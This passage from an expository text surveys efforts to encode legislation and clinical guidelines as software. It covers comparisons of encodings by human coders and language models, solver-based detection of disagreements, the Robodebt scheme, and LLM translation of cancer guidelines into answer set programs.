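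In *Rules as code, the rule of law*, Burton Crawford thinks the critics compare code with an ideal that no longer exists, in which citizens read legislation and reason about it. Much legislation is already a mass of detailed if-then provisions, and people learn about it from government websites. She and Janina Boughey found dozens of automated systems in Australia and the United Kingdom that give people information about their legal position. Burton Crawford argues that since people will rely on these systems anyway, drafting laws in a form that programmers can translate accurately would reduce errors. But she asks whether legislatures should pass laws that nobody can follow without software.

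Her argument is strongest for the detailed provisions she describes. It doesn't meet Pasquale's demand that a person be responsible when an official cuts off a benefit because a claimant lacked a "good reason" for missing an appointment. It also doesn't show that the programmer should decide what a good reason is.

In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), the American legal scholar Harry Surden argues that the law is much more determinate in some areas than in others. The success of software for routine tax returns is therefore poor evidence about hard constitutional cases, and vice versa. Determinacy can also vary within a single section. Under section 40, a program can approve 20 pages from a 200-page book without chapters, but a person has to weigh the five considerations for 21 pages.

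## Do different people and models formalize the same rule alike?

Different people and models often formalize the same rule differently, even when it looks precise. Programmers, law students and language models have encoded the same provisions and produced programs that, in some cases, give different results for the same person. Many of these differences come from mistakes, but some come from wording that lawyers also dispute.

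Comparing independent encodings tests whether a text determines a single specification. If it does, competent people working separately should produce programs that give the same answer for every possible set of facts. If the answers differ, somebody made a mistake, the encoders relied on different background information, or the text allows more than one reading. Finding a difference doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the test works even for a new law that no court has interpreted.

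Agreement is weaker evidence, because encoders can share a mistake, just as two doctors can share a wrong idea of frailty. If ten programmers all replaced "a reasonable time" in the invented housing rule with 30 days, their programs would give the same answer in every case and would all be wrong. Language models may be especially prone to shared errors, since they are trained on much of the same text.

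### Three coders and a copyright act

The three coders in the Australian copyright experiment spent the first week separately encoding four fair-dealing exceptions, including section 40. The researchers then used software to compare the terms each coder had defined and the rules built from them. At the start of the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on basic terms. They then worked alone again to encode three other sections, which set out what copyright covers and what infringes it.

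The table gives the average similarity between pairs of coders, in percent. The second row repeats the comparison after the researchers tidied up the code.

| | Terms, week 1 | Terms, week 2 | Rules, week 1 | Rules, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4.27 | 57.64 | 0 | 1.01 |
| After tidying | 39.62 | 84.86 | 16.85 | 38.72 |

Much of the difference behind the 4.27 percent figure was in wording. The software treated two terms as different if one coder had used another tense or an extra "the". Standardizing such details raised the first week's figure to almost 40 percent without changing any coder's interpretation of the law.

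The increase between the weeks also doesn't show how much the meeting helped. The researchers used different provisions in the second week to keep the coders from getting used to the text, but the second set may have been easier to encode the same way. The coders also had another week of practice by then, and there were only three of them.

Even the tidied figures measure whether the coders wrote similar rules, not whether their programs would reach the same decisions. For example, one provision gives authors a right over commercial rental, except for computer programs. One coder wrote this as a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", while another wrote three rules with an exception and a priority. The researchers considered both versions sound, but a textual comparison counts them as different.

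Other differences could matter in court. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court has considered the two words separately. One of the three coders also recorded the five fair-dealing considerations as ordinary conditions, although the Act requires the court to consider them. A similarity score gives these choices no more weight than a spelling difference.

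### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy rule

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that advises people on their debts, then tested what the resulting encodings did. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the provision lists some that survive it. The teams received the parts on fraud, family support such as child support, and certain education debts. Those education debts survive unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt has to be assessed separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan must still pay the child support but may be able to cancel the loan.

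Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from each type of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that the student loan might be cancelled. Several teams thought that people could escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text said. Those teams' tools would have matched on that point.

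Problems often began when the law students wrote the law down as an outline or flowchart for their computer scientist partners. They did not misstate the law when they discussed it with their partners directly. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt for fraud, and several outlines didn't cover a person with two kinds of debt. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the code worked and the two partners kept checking each other's understanding.

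"Undue hardship" caused a different problem, because courts use two tests. Most federal appeals circuits follow the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to prove, among other things, that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living if they had to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. Five of the six teams with a law student made the standard stricter for debtors than the courts do, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line because they wanted categories that a computer could sort people into, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line.

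Among the teams without a law student, six just asked users whether they faced undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability law that was about employers. One left out undue hardship, so its tool treated every student loan as surviving bankruptcy. Of all fifteen tools, six were too strict about hardship and thirteen were wrong about how the debts related to each other.

The participants were students or recent graduates who had at most five hours for the work, so the results apply better to a legal hackathon than to an established maker of tax software. Still, 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases.

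Training and selection probably help a great deal. Cristani and colleagues, whose encoding of the Italian homicide law appears above, started with thirty people, taught them defeasible deontic logic and kept the fourteen who passed a trial. These coders encoded seven legal texts and a set of test scenarios, with an average error rate of about 6 percent. Cristani and colleagues say the procedure biased this figure, because the coders had exchanged and corrected their work before the tests and the same group encoded both the laws and the scenarios.

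Even there, two experts could disagree about the result. In the case of Mario, who poisoned his brother after years of abuse, one expert argued that the abuse was provocation, which reduces a sentence. That expert thought the provocation could offset the use of poison but probably not the premeditation. Better coding would not settle how much weight a court should give the provocation.

### How a solver finds a disagreement

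Escher and colleagues found the errors by inventing debtors and running them through each tool. A solver can search all possible cases instead. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, explain the method with an invented rule on personal data. An organization may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if

- (a) the retention period has expired;
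- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The rule leaves unclear whether (a) and (b) are alternatives or must both hold. One encoder joins them with "or" and the other with "and". In their formulas below, L stands for "legal basis", P for "period expired" and R for "erasure requested".

```
Encoding 1:  may keep = L and not (P or R)
Encoding 2:  may keep = L and not (P and R)
```

| L | P | R | Encoding 1 | Encoding 2 |
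|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | May keep | May keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Must delete | May keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Must delete | May keep |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Must delete | Must delete |
| No | Either | Either | May not keep | May not keep |

A person can write out the whole table for three conditions, but 30 conditions would need over a billion rows. The program therefore gives the solver a single formula that is true exactly when the two encodings differ. In this example, the formula simplifies to L ∧ (P ⊕ R), where ⊕ means that exactly one of P and R is true. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true.

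1. The solver looks for values that make the formula true and finds, say, L and P true and R false.
2. The program tries to drop each fact in turn, and keeps a fact only if the encodings might agree without it. All three are necessary here. In a longer rule, this step would remove the conditions that make no difference to the dispute.
3. The program excludes the case it has found and calls the solver again, which returns L and R true and P false.
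4. The program excludes that case too, and the solver finds no more. The list is complete.

If the first search had found no difference, the solver would have proved that the encodings were equivalent, meaning they give the same answer in every case. When it does find a difference, a language model can turn the facts into a scenario for a lawyer to judge. In Vernie and Grabmair's example, a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. Encoding 1 forbids the hospital to keep the records, but encoding 2 allows it.

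Real encodings rarely use the same list of conditions. One encoder may treat an erasure request as a single fact, while another splits it into the two ways a person can make one. The method compares encodings at the most detailed level they share, which here is the request itself, so it would miss a dispute about whether a telephone call counts as a request. It also treats the conditions as independent, so some of the disagreements it finds could involve combinations of facts that never occur.

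### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, encode ten provisions of EU law. The provisions covered topics such as data protection, unfair contract terms and state aid. Each provision had to lead to a yes-or-no result, such as "the practice is prohibited". This gave 90 encodings and 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision.

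Claude Opus 4.6 then decided which conditions in the different encodings meant the same thing. The researchers chose it because its results were consistent across repeated runs, but its accuracy rate is unknown. In manual checks, they found its matches mostly accurate, though it sometimes missed matches they would have made.

The analysis excluded 56 pairs that had too little in common to compare. Among pairs with very little overlap, 97 percent came out as equivalent because the solver had almost nothing to compare. About half of the remaining 304 pairs were equivalent, and each of the others had between one and 58,283 distinct patterns of disagreement.

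The share of conditions that two encodings had in common was almost unrelated to the number of times their answers disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A reviewer comparing two diagrams with the same headings could easily miss that one has an "and" where the other has an "or".

Two encodings count as non-equivalent if they differ in a single case, however rare, so the figure of one half does not mean that half of all people would get a different answer. The pairs are also not independent, since each encoding belongs to eight of them. One disputed word could split nine encodings of a provision into groups of four and five, and 20 of the 36 pairs would then disagree even if the encodings within each group agreed perfectly.

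The most striking disagreement concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. One paragraph bans systems that use biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to sort people by race or other sensitive traits. It then says the ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

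In the test case, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces but does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit it, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it. The ninth model's encoding did not contain this fork.

The dispute has the same form as the one about deleting data. Gemini's encoding joins the two halves of the exception with "or", so police use alone is enough to escape the ban, while Claude's uses "and", which requires both halves. Vernie and Grabmair found a similar dispute among people. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading.

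A second case came from a mistake Kimi K2.5 made in encoding EU consumer law. The law can treat a contract term as unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually, and a business that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 turned this rule about proof into an extra requirement, so its encoding allowed review of a term only if the business had drafted it in advance and had also failed to prove negotiation. Under this encoding, a gym could limit its liability for injuries to €500 because the manager had made up the clause on the spot.

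GLM-5.1's encoding gave the right answer about the gym, but it shared another of Kimi's errors. Both encodings counted a term as not negotiated only if it was drafted in advance, whereas under the law that is just one case of a term nobody negotiated. Comparing the two encodings with the solver could not reveal this error because both contained it.

The experiment gave the models only the article they had to encode. A lawyer would also have consulted official guidance, court decisions and definitions elsewhere in the law. Each model encoded each provision only once, so the experiment does not show how often a model's encodings of the same provision would differ.

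### Comparison with an official version

In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) measured that variation using 95 expert-written decision models from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine. GPT-5.1 wrote five versions of each decision model. Each time, it received the relevant articles of law and a different example from another activity.

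Graus could compare answers for 58 of the 95, on 13,080 combinations of inputs. For these, he also told GPT-5.1 which inputs to use and which outputs to produce. On average, its versions gave the official answer in 51 to 53 percent of cases. The figure was about 60 percent for the decision models that check whether an application meets the submission requirements, which have only two possible answers, so random guessing would match half the time.

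The attempts differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Counting only the best of the five attempts, Graus found that 19 of the 58 matched the official version completely and 29 matched it in at least 90 percent of cases. But he needed the official version to identify the best attempt, and an agency encoding a new law would not have an official version to compare against.

Structural similarity to the official version again did not guarantee the same answers. One version of the wind-turbine noise rules closely resembled the official diagram but gave the same answer in only 30 percent of cases. One version of the alarm-system rules had two decision steps instead of the official nine but matched on every test, because the official version included steps that only passed information along.

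These results probably understate what language models can do now. Graus used one model, with its reasoning switched off, and newer models have been far more accurate at translating tax forms. The test also gave rare combinations of facts as much weight as common ones. Some mismatches had nothing to do with the law. Of the 24 official models that determine whether someone needs a permit, 17 contained a placeholder input that should always be false, but the tests set it to true half the time.

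An official version is a useful standard, but it is still one interpretation. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) instead relied on reviewers to check autoformalization, the translation of ordinary text into a formal language by a model. One AI agent invented a situation, encoded the relevant article of the GDPR and listed the facts. Four other agents scored the realism of the situation, the format, the logic and the law, each out of 100. Examples with an average score above 70 went to human reviewers.

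Because examples were filtered by their average score, one with zero for the law and full marks for everything else would score 75 and pass. 400 examples passed. The reviewers selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert checked the result. Because the reviewers selected only examples that seemed clear, the results can't be used to estimate an overall error rate. Each of the six reviewers looked at different examples, so Nguyen and colleagues could not measure whether the reviewers agreed.

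One failed encoding involved a manufacturer that hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. The encoding applied that exception to the whole program, so it also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to use the workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The rule was well-formed and logically consistent, but the agent had left out a condition about who was using the data, and the automated checks did not catch the omission.

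The agents did better with the right to take one's data to another company. That right depends on a short list of conditions, such as whether the company processes the data automatically. The agents had more trouble with rights that allow no balancing against other interests and with violations that consist of failing to act.

### Mistakes, missing context and ambiguity

Whether a better model would remove a disagreement depends on its cause. The table sorts some of the examples.

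| Disagreement | Cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep asking questions after a user reports child support | Coding mistake | A test case with two kinds of debt |
| Whether the gym's clause can escape review | Coding mistake | A closer reading of the rule on proof |
| Whether "undue hardship" has the meaning it has in disability law | Missing context | Bankruptcy decisions |
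| Whether police use alone escapes the AI Act's ban | Legal ambiguity | A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Which test of "undue hardship" applies nationwide | Legal ambiguity | The Supreme Court or Congress |

Coding mistakes should become rarer as models improve, and solvers can already find many of them. Missing context is also fairly easy to fix by supplying the rest of the law, the guidance and the leading cases. It is harder to notice that context is missing, just as a programmer may not notice that a function relies on an unwritten assumption.

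In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students marked up 200 provisions, with two or three students on each task, without seeing the rest of each law. One provision let businesses keep selling stock labeled before a certain date. Some students marked it as an exception and others didn't, because they couldn't check whether there was a general rule for it to depart from.

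Their agreement, corrected for chance, depended heavily on what they had to find. It was 0.91 for references to other laws and 0.85 for quantities, but 0.61 for exceptions and 0.25 for powers to impose duties on others. For example, "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" could be an obligation, a power or both. An encoder has to make such distinctions before writing a rule.

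The students then learned where they had disagreed, though not what the others had written, and could revise their answers. Agreement on exceptions rose to 0.79, which suggests that many of the differences had been careless mistakes. Agreement on powers rose only to 0.35. One of the researchers then corrected what looked like remaining mistakes, hoping to leave only real disagreements. Agreement became nearly perfect for most categories, but the researchers doubted this result because he had probably imposed his own interpretation.

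Sorting disagreements by cause therefore takes judgment too. A practical way to do it would be to show both encoders the case on which they differ and see whether either withdraws its encoding. If neither does, both can read the same background material and try again. If they still disagree, the dispute is probably about the law, and someone with authority has to decide it.

Better models could hide that last kind of disagreement, but they cannot remove it. If all nine models gave the same reading of Article 5, the solver would find no difference on that point, even though no court had decided the question. Asking each model for every defensible reading, rather than just one, would reduce this risk.

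### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by automatically comparing people's annual income in tax office records with the earnings they had reported every fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the government often spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment on that basis.

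The benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, not on their average. Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income of A$16,900 averages A$650 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rate), the averaging rule would reduce each of her 13 payments by A$250, and she would receive a demand for A$3,250 that she did not owe.

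Comparing the software with an independent encoding of the legislation might have helped her, because the two would have given different results for almost anyone whose earnings varied. Proving that the software divided by 26 correctly would not have helped. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that link the scheme's design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and suggest that this attitude contributed to hasty development and a lack of testing.

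In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, including debts the government agreed to drop. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the legislation.

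## How much of a clinical guideline can be made executable?

A recommendation in a clinical guideline can be executed by software if it links a specific action to something in the patient's record. Many recommendations do this, and in a 2026 study a language model correctly translated most of those it was given from two cancer guidelines. Other recommendations are harder to encode, partly because guidelines are meant for doctors, who fill gaps from their training.

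### From text to running software

A computer-interpretable guideline is a clinical guideline encoded so that software can apply it to a patient's data. *A survey of computable biomedical knowledge repositories* describes a four-level framework by Boxwala and colleagues for turning guideline text into software. HL7, an organization that sets standards for exchanging health data, uses the same levels in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, the current international standard for encoding guidelines.

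The table follows one rule through the levels. Anani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*, took the rule from European stroke guidelines. The versions of the rule at levels 2 to 4 are illustrations. That paper's author list comes from *Data in Diabetic Foot Care*.

| Level | Usual author | The oxygen rule |
|---|---|---|
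| 1. Narrative text | Guideline developer | Give oxygen if the patient's oxygen saturation is below 95 percent |
| 2. Semi-structured | Clinical expert | A flowchart: measure saturation, compare it with 95, give oxygen or keep monitoring |
| 3. Structured | Knowledge engineer | A rule that connects the standard code for oxygen saturation to a coded order for oxygen |
| 4. Executable | Local software team | An alert that reads the monitors on one hospital's stroke ward |

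Hospitals can share the first three levels, but the fourth works only at the site it was built for. People also add details as they encode a guideline. When Anani and colleagues encoded the oxygen rule, their program recorded a nasal cannula as the means of delivery, which the rule doesn't mention, because the form had a field for it that somebody had to fill in.

### Four guideline languages

Researchers have developed many languages for the third level. One of them, Arden Syntax, represents single decisions. Each of its Medical Logic Modules specifies the event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to take. One module might alert a doctor whenever the laboratory reports very low blood glucose. But treating a chronic disease involves many decisions that depend on one another, often over years.

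GLIF, PROforma and Asbru represent guidelines as networks of decisions and actions. GLIF describes a guideline as a flowchart whose steps can repeat or contain further flowcharts. Its developers intended it as a common format for exchanging guidelines between groups that used different guideline languages (Seneviratne, Das and colleagues, 2023, *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*).

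PROforma has four kinds of task: an enquiry requests data, a decision chooses between options, an action is a step for somebody to carry out, and a plan groups other tasks. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used it for a system in which pharmacists monitored people with high blood pressure. The program requested the patient's data and then chose between an urgent referral, different treatment, and another check in two, four or eight weeks. If a patient needed a second drug, the program left the choice of drug to the family doctor. Sutton and colleagues could have encoded that choice too, but thought doctors would trust the system more if they chose the drug themselves.

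Asbru is the most detailed about time. It represents treatment as a hierarchy of plans, each with conditions for starting, suspending, restarting, aborting and completing it. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* explains that Asbru also records the intentions behind a plan. A process intention might be that the patient takes a beta blocker twice a day, and an outcome intention that diastolic blood pressure falls below 85. An Asbru guideline can therefore include part of the specification needed to verify it.

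According to *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*, these languages have had little practical use, largely because guideline models and patient records describe the same facts differently.

### The curly braces problem

Arden Syntax shows this mismatch clearly. In a simplified module for low blood glucose, the part in curly braces queries the hospital's own database.

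```
data:    glucose := read last {local query for blood glucose}
logic:   if glucose < 3 then conclude true
action:  write "Blood glucose is dangerously low"
```

Another hospital can copy everything except the query that retrieves patient data, which its own programmers have to rewrite. Suppose the program warns when glucose is below 3 millimoles per liter, but the second hospital stores glucose in milligrams per deciliter, where the same threshold is 54. If its query returns a reading of 45 without converting the units, the program gives no warning because 45 is not below 3, even though the patient is in danger. A proof about the shared logic would not reveal this mistake, because it is in the query.

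FHIR, HL7's standard format for health data, addresses part of the problem by giving laboratory results, diagnoses and prescriptions a common structure. *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Edition 3.0* adds syntax for reading FHIR data. HL7's guideline standard, often called CPG-on-FHIR, represents the guideline itself in FHIR. A recommendation becomes an event, a condition and an action. For example, the event could be a new oxygen saturation reading, the condition a value below 95%, and the action an order for oxygen. A separate language, Clinical Quality Language, expresses the logic. The current release of CPG-on-FHIR is version 2.0.0, and version 3.0.0 is in ballot.

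Anyone encoding a guideline in the standard has to answer questions that the text often leaves open, such as which data establish that a patient is eligible and what to do if some are missing. Hospitals still have to map their own records to the shared definitions. HL7 also cautions that a valid encoding, a working service, use by clinicians and better patient outcomes are different results that each need their own evaluation. There is little evidence on the later ones. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of automated guideline development and found none that evaluated its software inside an operating guideline program.

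### When to act and what to do

Putting a recommendation into a data format cannot fix it if its meaning is unclear. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) lists 31 questions for finding such recommendations, ideally before publication. The questions that matter most are about decidability, which is whether it is clear when to act, and executability, which is whether it is clear what to do. Executability here refers to whether a clinician can understand the instruction, and GLIA has separate, optional questions about software.

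| Recommendation | Clear when to act? | Clear what to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give clot-dissolving treatment if the stroke severity score is above 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Do not give clot-dissolving treatment if the stroke symptoms are unclear | No | Yes |
| Provide individualized management when necessary | No | No |

The two stroke recommendations come from the list of 19 reasons to withhold treatment that Anani and colleagues tried to encode. The last one is invented, but it combines two phrases that Shiffman and colleagues found in a draft guideline on fluid in children's ears.

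Some failures are easy to fix. The same draft told doctors to record certain findings at the "initial assessment" of a child. A doctor who sees the child repeatedly may not know which assessment counts as initial, so the published guideline says "at each assessment" instead. Two groups of experts agreed on which of three recommendations would be easiest to implement (aspirin after a heart attack) and which would be hardest (evaluating unexplained fainting). But when Shiffman and colleagues published GLIA, they had not yet measured how consistently different people answer its questions.

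Anani and colleagues encoded 14 of the 19 reasons. The other five contained words such as "unclear", "major" and "recent", or left out a time, such as the interval between two attempts to lower the patient's blood pressure. A stroke physician on the team could explain each one, but the team thought an objective definition would require several experts to agree.

Some of the 14 still depend on a doctor's judgment. One is "suspected septic shock". For diagnoses like this, the team added a field to the patient record where a doctor can mark a diagnosis as suspected or certain. Another is "severe heart failure", which the program looks for among the recorded diagnoses. In both cases a doctor makes the judgment earlier, when filling in the record. The severity score also starts with an examination, and 58 of the team's 80 rules calculate it from findings that a clinician has to supply.

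The program's results matched a manual check for all 49 invented patients. This is good evidence that the rules did what the team intended, but weaker evidence that they reflect the guideline correctly, because the same team had interpreted it.

### Knowledge the text leaves out

A recommendation can be clear to doctors and still lack information that a program needs. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues, 2010) describes software that flags prescriptions departing from French guidelines. One of its examples, from an older diabetes guideline, recommends metformin as the first treatment and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (AGI) as the second.

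This one sentence covers six situations, because the patient may be at either stage and the doctor may prescribe metformin, an AGI or something else. Three of the six call for criticism, each with a different explanation. A programmer can't simply split the sentence into two independent rules, because "second" means that metformin was unsuitable or did not work well enough.

The software also needed a rule that a doctor can lower the dose of a drug that causes side effects. Doctors learn this in training, so guidelines seldom mention it. Lamy and colleagues wrote eight general recommendations of this sort to use with all their guidelines, and allowed exceptions. For example, lowering the dose doesn't work for bupropion, because its effective range is too narrow.

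To validate most of their rules, they derived a decision tree from the finished program and compared it with the original guideline. They first chose a few values for each patient characteristic, such as ages of 14, 18, 35 and 75, and ran the program on every combination. An algorithm then built a tree that matched the program's output on all of those combinations. This method can expose an omission that nobody thought to test for, but it could miss a mistake that affects only patients aged 60 to 70. The team also couldn't use it for high blood pressure, which had too many combinations and would have produced an unreadable tree.

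Precise guidelines can become too large to encode easily by hand. Seneviratne and colleagues extracted 19 criteria for breast cancer stages from the seventh edition of the American staging manual and 407 from the eighth, which added biological markers to the anatomical features. They used scripts to generate the formal definitions.

### Proving properties of a guideline

Once a guideline has an exact meaning, people can try to prove that it behaves as intended. Protocure, a European research project of the 2000s, did this by translating guidelines into Asbru and then into the logic of KIV, an interactive proof assistant.

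One of the guidelines concerned type 2 diabetes. A simple version might have four steps: diet, one drug, two drugs and insulin. One useful property to prove is that anyone whose blood glucose stays high eventually moves to the next step. Another is that nobody receives two drugs before trying one. Both depend only on the guideline's own rules, so a failed proof points to a gap or an error in those rules or in their translation.

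To prove that a treatment works, researchers have to add assumptions about the body, such as how a drug affects glucose in a patient who still produces some insulin. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) gives the example of proving that the patient will reach the third step and be cured in it. If an assumption is wrong, the treatment can fail even though the proof is valid.

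The 2008 paper, which covers proofs about fragments of a guideline, reports that the KIV proofs were relatively elegant and that this could help persuade doctors that a guideline meets their standards. It also reports that interactive proof would severely slow down writing a guideline because it requires specialists. That objection is probably weaker now, since an AI agent proved dozens of functions correct in the tax-form experiment, but doctors would still have to check the medical assumptions.

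Other formal checks have found faults that reviewers often missed. Altammami and colleagues list contradictory recommendations, dead-end paths and overlapping medication schedules. In one study of high blood pressure, guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6 percent of the theoretically possible patient profiles but 55 percent of patients. The difference suggests that the guidelines mainly addressed common cases. Even so, software that followed only the text would have offered no advice for nearly half the patients.

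### A patient under three sets of rules

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but many patients have several. In November 2015, an American database listed 486 guidelines for high blood pressure, 517 for heart failure and 129 for atrial fibrillation, according to *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*. One person can have all three conditions. Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that the models in them rarely accounted for a patient's other diseases (*Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*).

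A solver can find conflicts that are hard to see. Suppose a patient has had a minor stroke and also has a stomach ulcer. The following rules are simplified, but the last line describes a real interaction, in which omeprazole makes clopidogrel less effective.

```
Stroke guideline:    aspirin or clopidogrel
Ulcer guideline:     omeprazole, and not aspirin
Interaction list:    not (clopidogrel and omeprazole)
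```

Any two of these lines are compatible, so a person comparing them in pairs would miss the conflict, but the solver tries to satisfy all three at once.

1. The ulcer guideline requires omeprazole and rules out aspirin.
2. Without aspirin, the stroke guideline requires clopidogrel.
3. The interaction list forbids clopidogrel with omeprazole, so no combination of drugs satisfies all the rules.

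The solver can also report the smallest set of rules that causes the conflict, which here is all three. If the ulcer guideline also allowed pantoprazole, a similar drug that interferes less with clopidogrel, the solver would return clopidogrel and pantoprazole as a solution.

Without such an alternative, somebody has to decide which rule to override. A doctor might accept aspirin together with omeprazole if another stroke seems more dangerous than a bleeding ulcer. The solver can list the ways to restore consistency, but choosing between them requires medical judgment or a priority already written down by experts. The solver also can't find a conflict if nobody has encoded the interaction, or if two guidelines use different codes for the same drug.

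A guideline organization could run these checks before publication. Twenty guidelines give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is a lot of work for a committee but very little for a solver.

### Turning NICE's cancer guidelines into rules

Encoding guidelines by hand is slow, so researchers have tried language models. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert the diagnosis and staging sections of guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programs. These programs consist of rules and constraints, and a solver works out what follows from them. In the example below, ":-" means "if".

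```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")
```

The model first listed the medical terms in the text, such as diseases and tests. It then defined relations such as "have" and "offer", and then wrote the rules. A clinician could inspect and correct the result of each step. To apply the rules, the model extracted the relevant facts from a description of a patient, and the solver derived the recommendations.

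The pancreatic cancer guideline produced 40 rules and the lung cancer guideline 56. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and sorted it into one of five categories: correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or not translated. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.716 for each guideline. They rated most translations correct and rarely found invented content. In one case, the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline had only "CT", probably because the longer phrase appeared nearby.

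Omissions were more common. For example, the model sometimes dropped the word "urgent". The study defines "missing key information" as incomplete but still clinically effective, which seems generous if the missing word tells a doctor to act quickly on a suspected cancer.

The lung cancer results were weaker, perhaps because the six worked examples in the prompt all came from the pancreatic cancer guideline. For lung cancer, writing the rules in a single step was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant and the single-step method left more recommendations untranslated. Without examples, the model failed to write valid programs.

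Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists and compared the output with recommendations based on a clinician-validated interpretation of the guideline.

| Measure | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the program's recommendations that were correct | 0.894 |
| Recall | Share of the correct recommendations that the program made | 0.766 |
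| F1 | Combination of the two | 0.825 |

On average, the program missed nearly a quarter of what it should have recommended. Most of these errors came from patient facts that the model had left out or added wrongly, not from the rules. Factor ascription poses the same problem in law. The 20 patients triggered only about 64 percent of the rules. The team did not run the lung cancer rules on any patients.

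The model consistently failed to represent one recommendation about order, which was to offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct. It did not treat the drainage as a separate procedure, so its rule could recommend the scan but had no way to require that the scan come first. The language itself can express the missing condition. A constraint could exclude every answer in which the drainage goes ahead and no scan is on record:

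```
:- drain("bile duct"), not done("pancreatic protocol CT")
```

Adding this line would expose a different weakness, because answer set programs normally treat any fact missing from the program as false. If another hospital had done the scan and the result had not arrived, the program would conclude that no scan was done and block the drainage. Gupta and colleagues therefore want clinicians to oversee the data and to distinguish "absent" from "unknown". Whoever encodes the guideline could add "unknown" as a third value, but would then have to decide what the program should recommend in that case, which the guideline may not specify.

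Some recommendations were not about individual patients. One was that every cancer alliance, a regional network that coordinates cancer care in England, should have a system for rapid access to PET-CT scans. A rule about an individual patient cannot express this, but a health authority could write a separate rule about alliances and check it against waiting times. It would first have to decide how many days count as "rapid".

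### Simple referrals and detailed pathways

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a larger role in applying the guideline. A model first converts the guideline into a decision tree, which people check and correct. Ordinary software then follows the tree, asking GPT-4o a question about the patient at each branch, such as whether the headache began suddenly. When a diagnosis requires, say, two of three symptoms, the software asks GPT-4o about each one and then counts how many are present.

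The team tested the system on invented patient notes for three guidelines, measuring whether it correctly decided to refer the patient and whether it chose the right action from the guideline's full list. The table also shows the score that a program would get by referring everyone, calculated from the number of cases.

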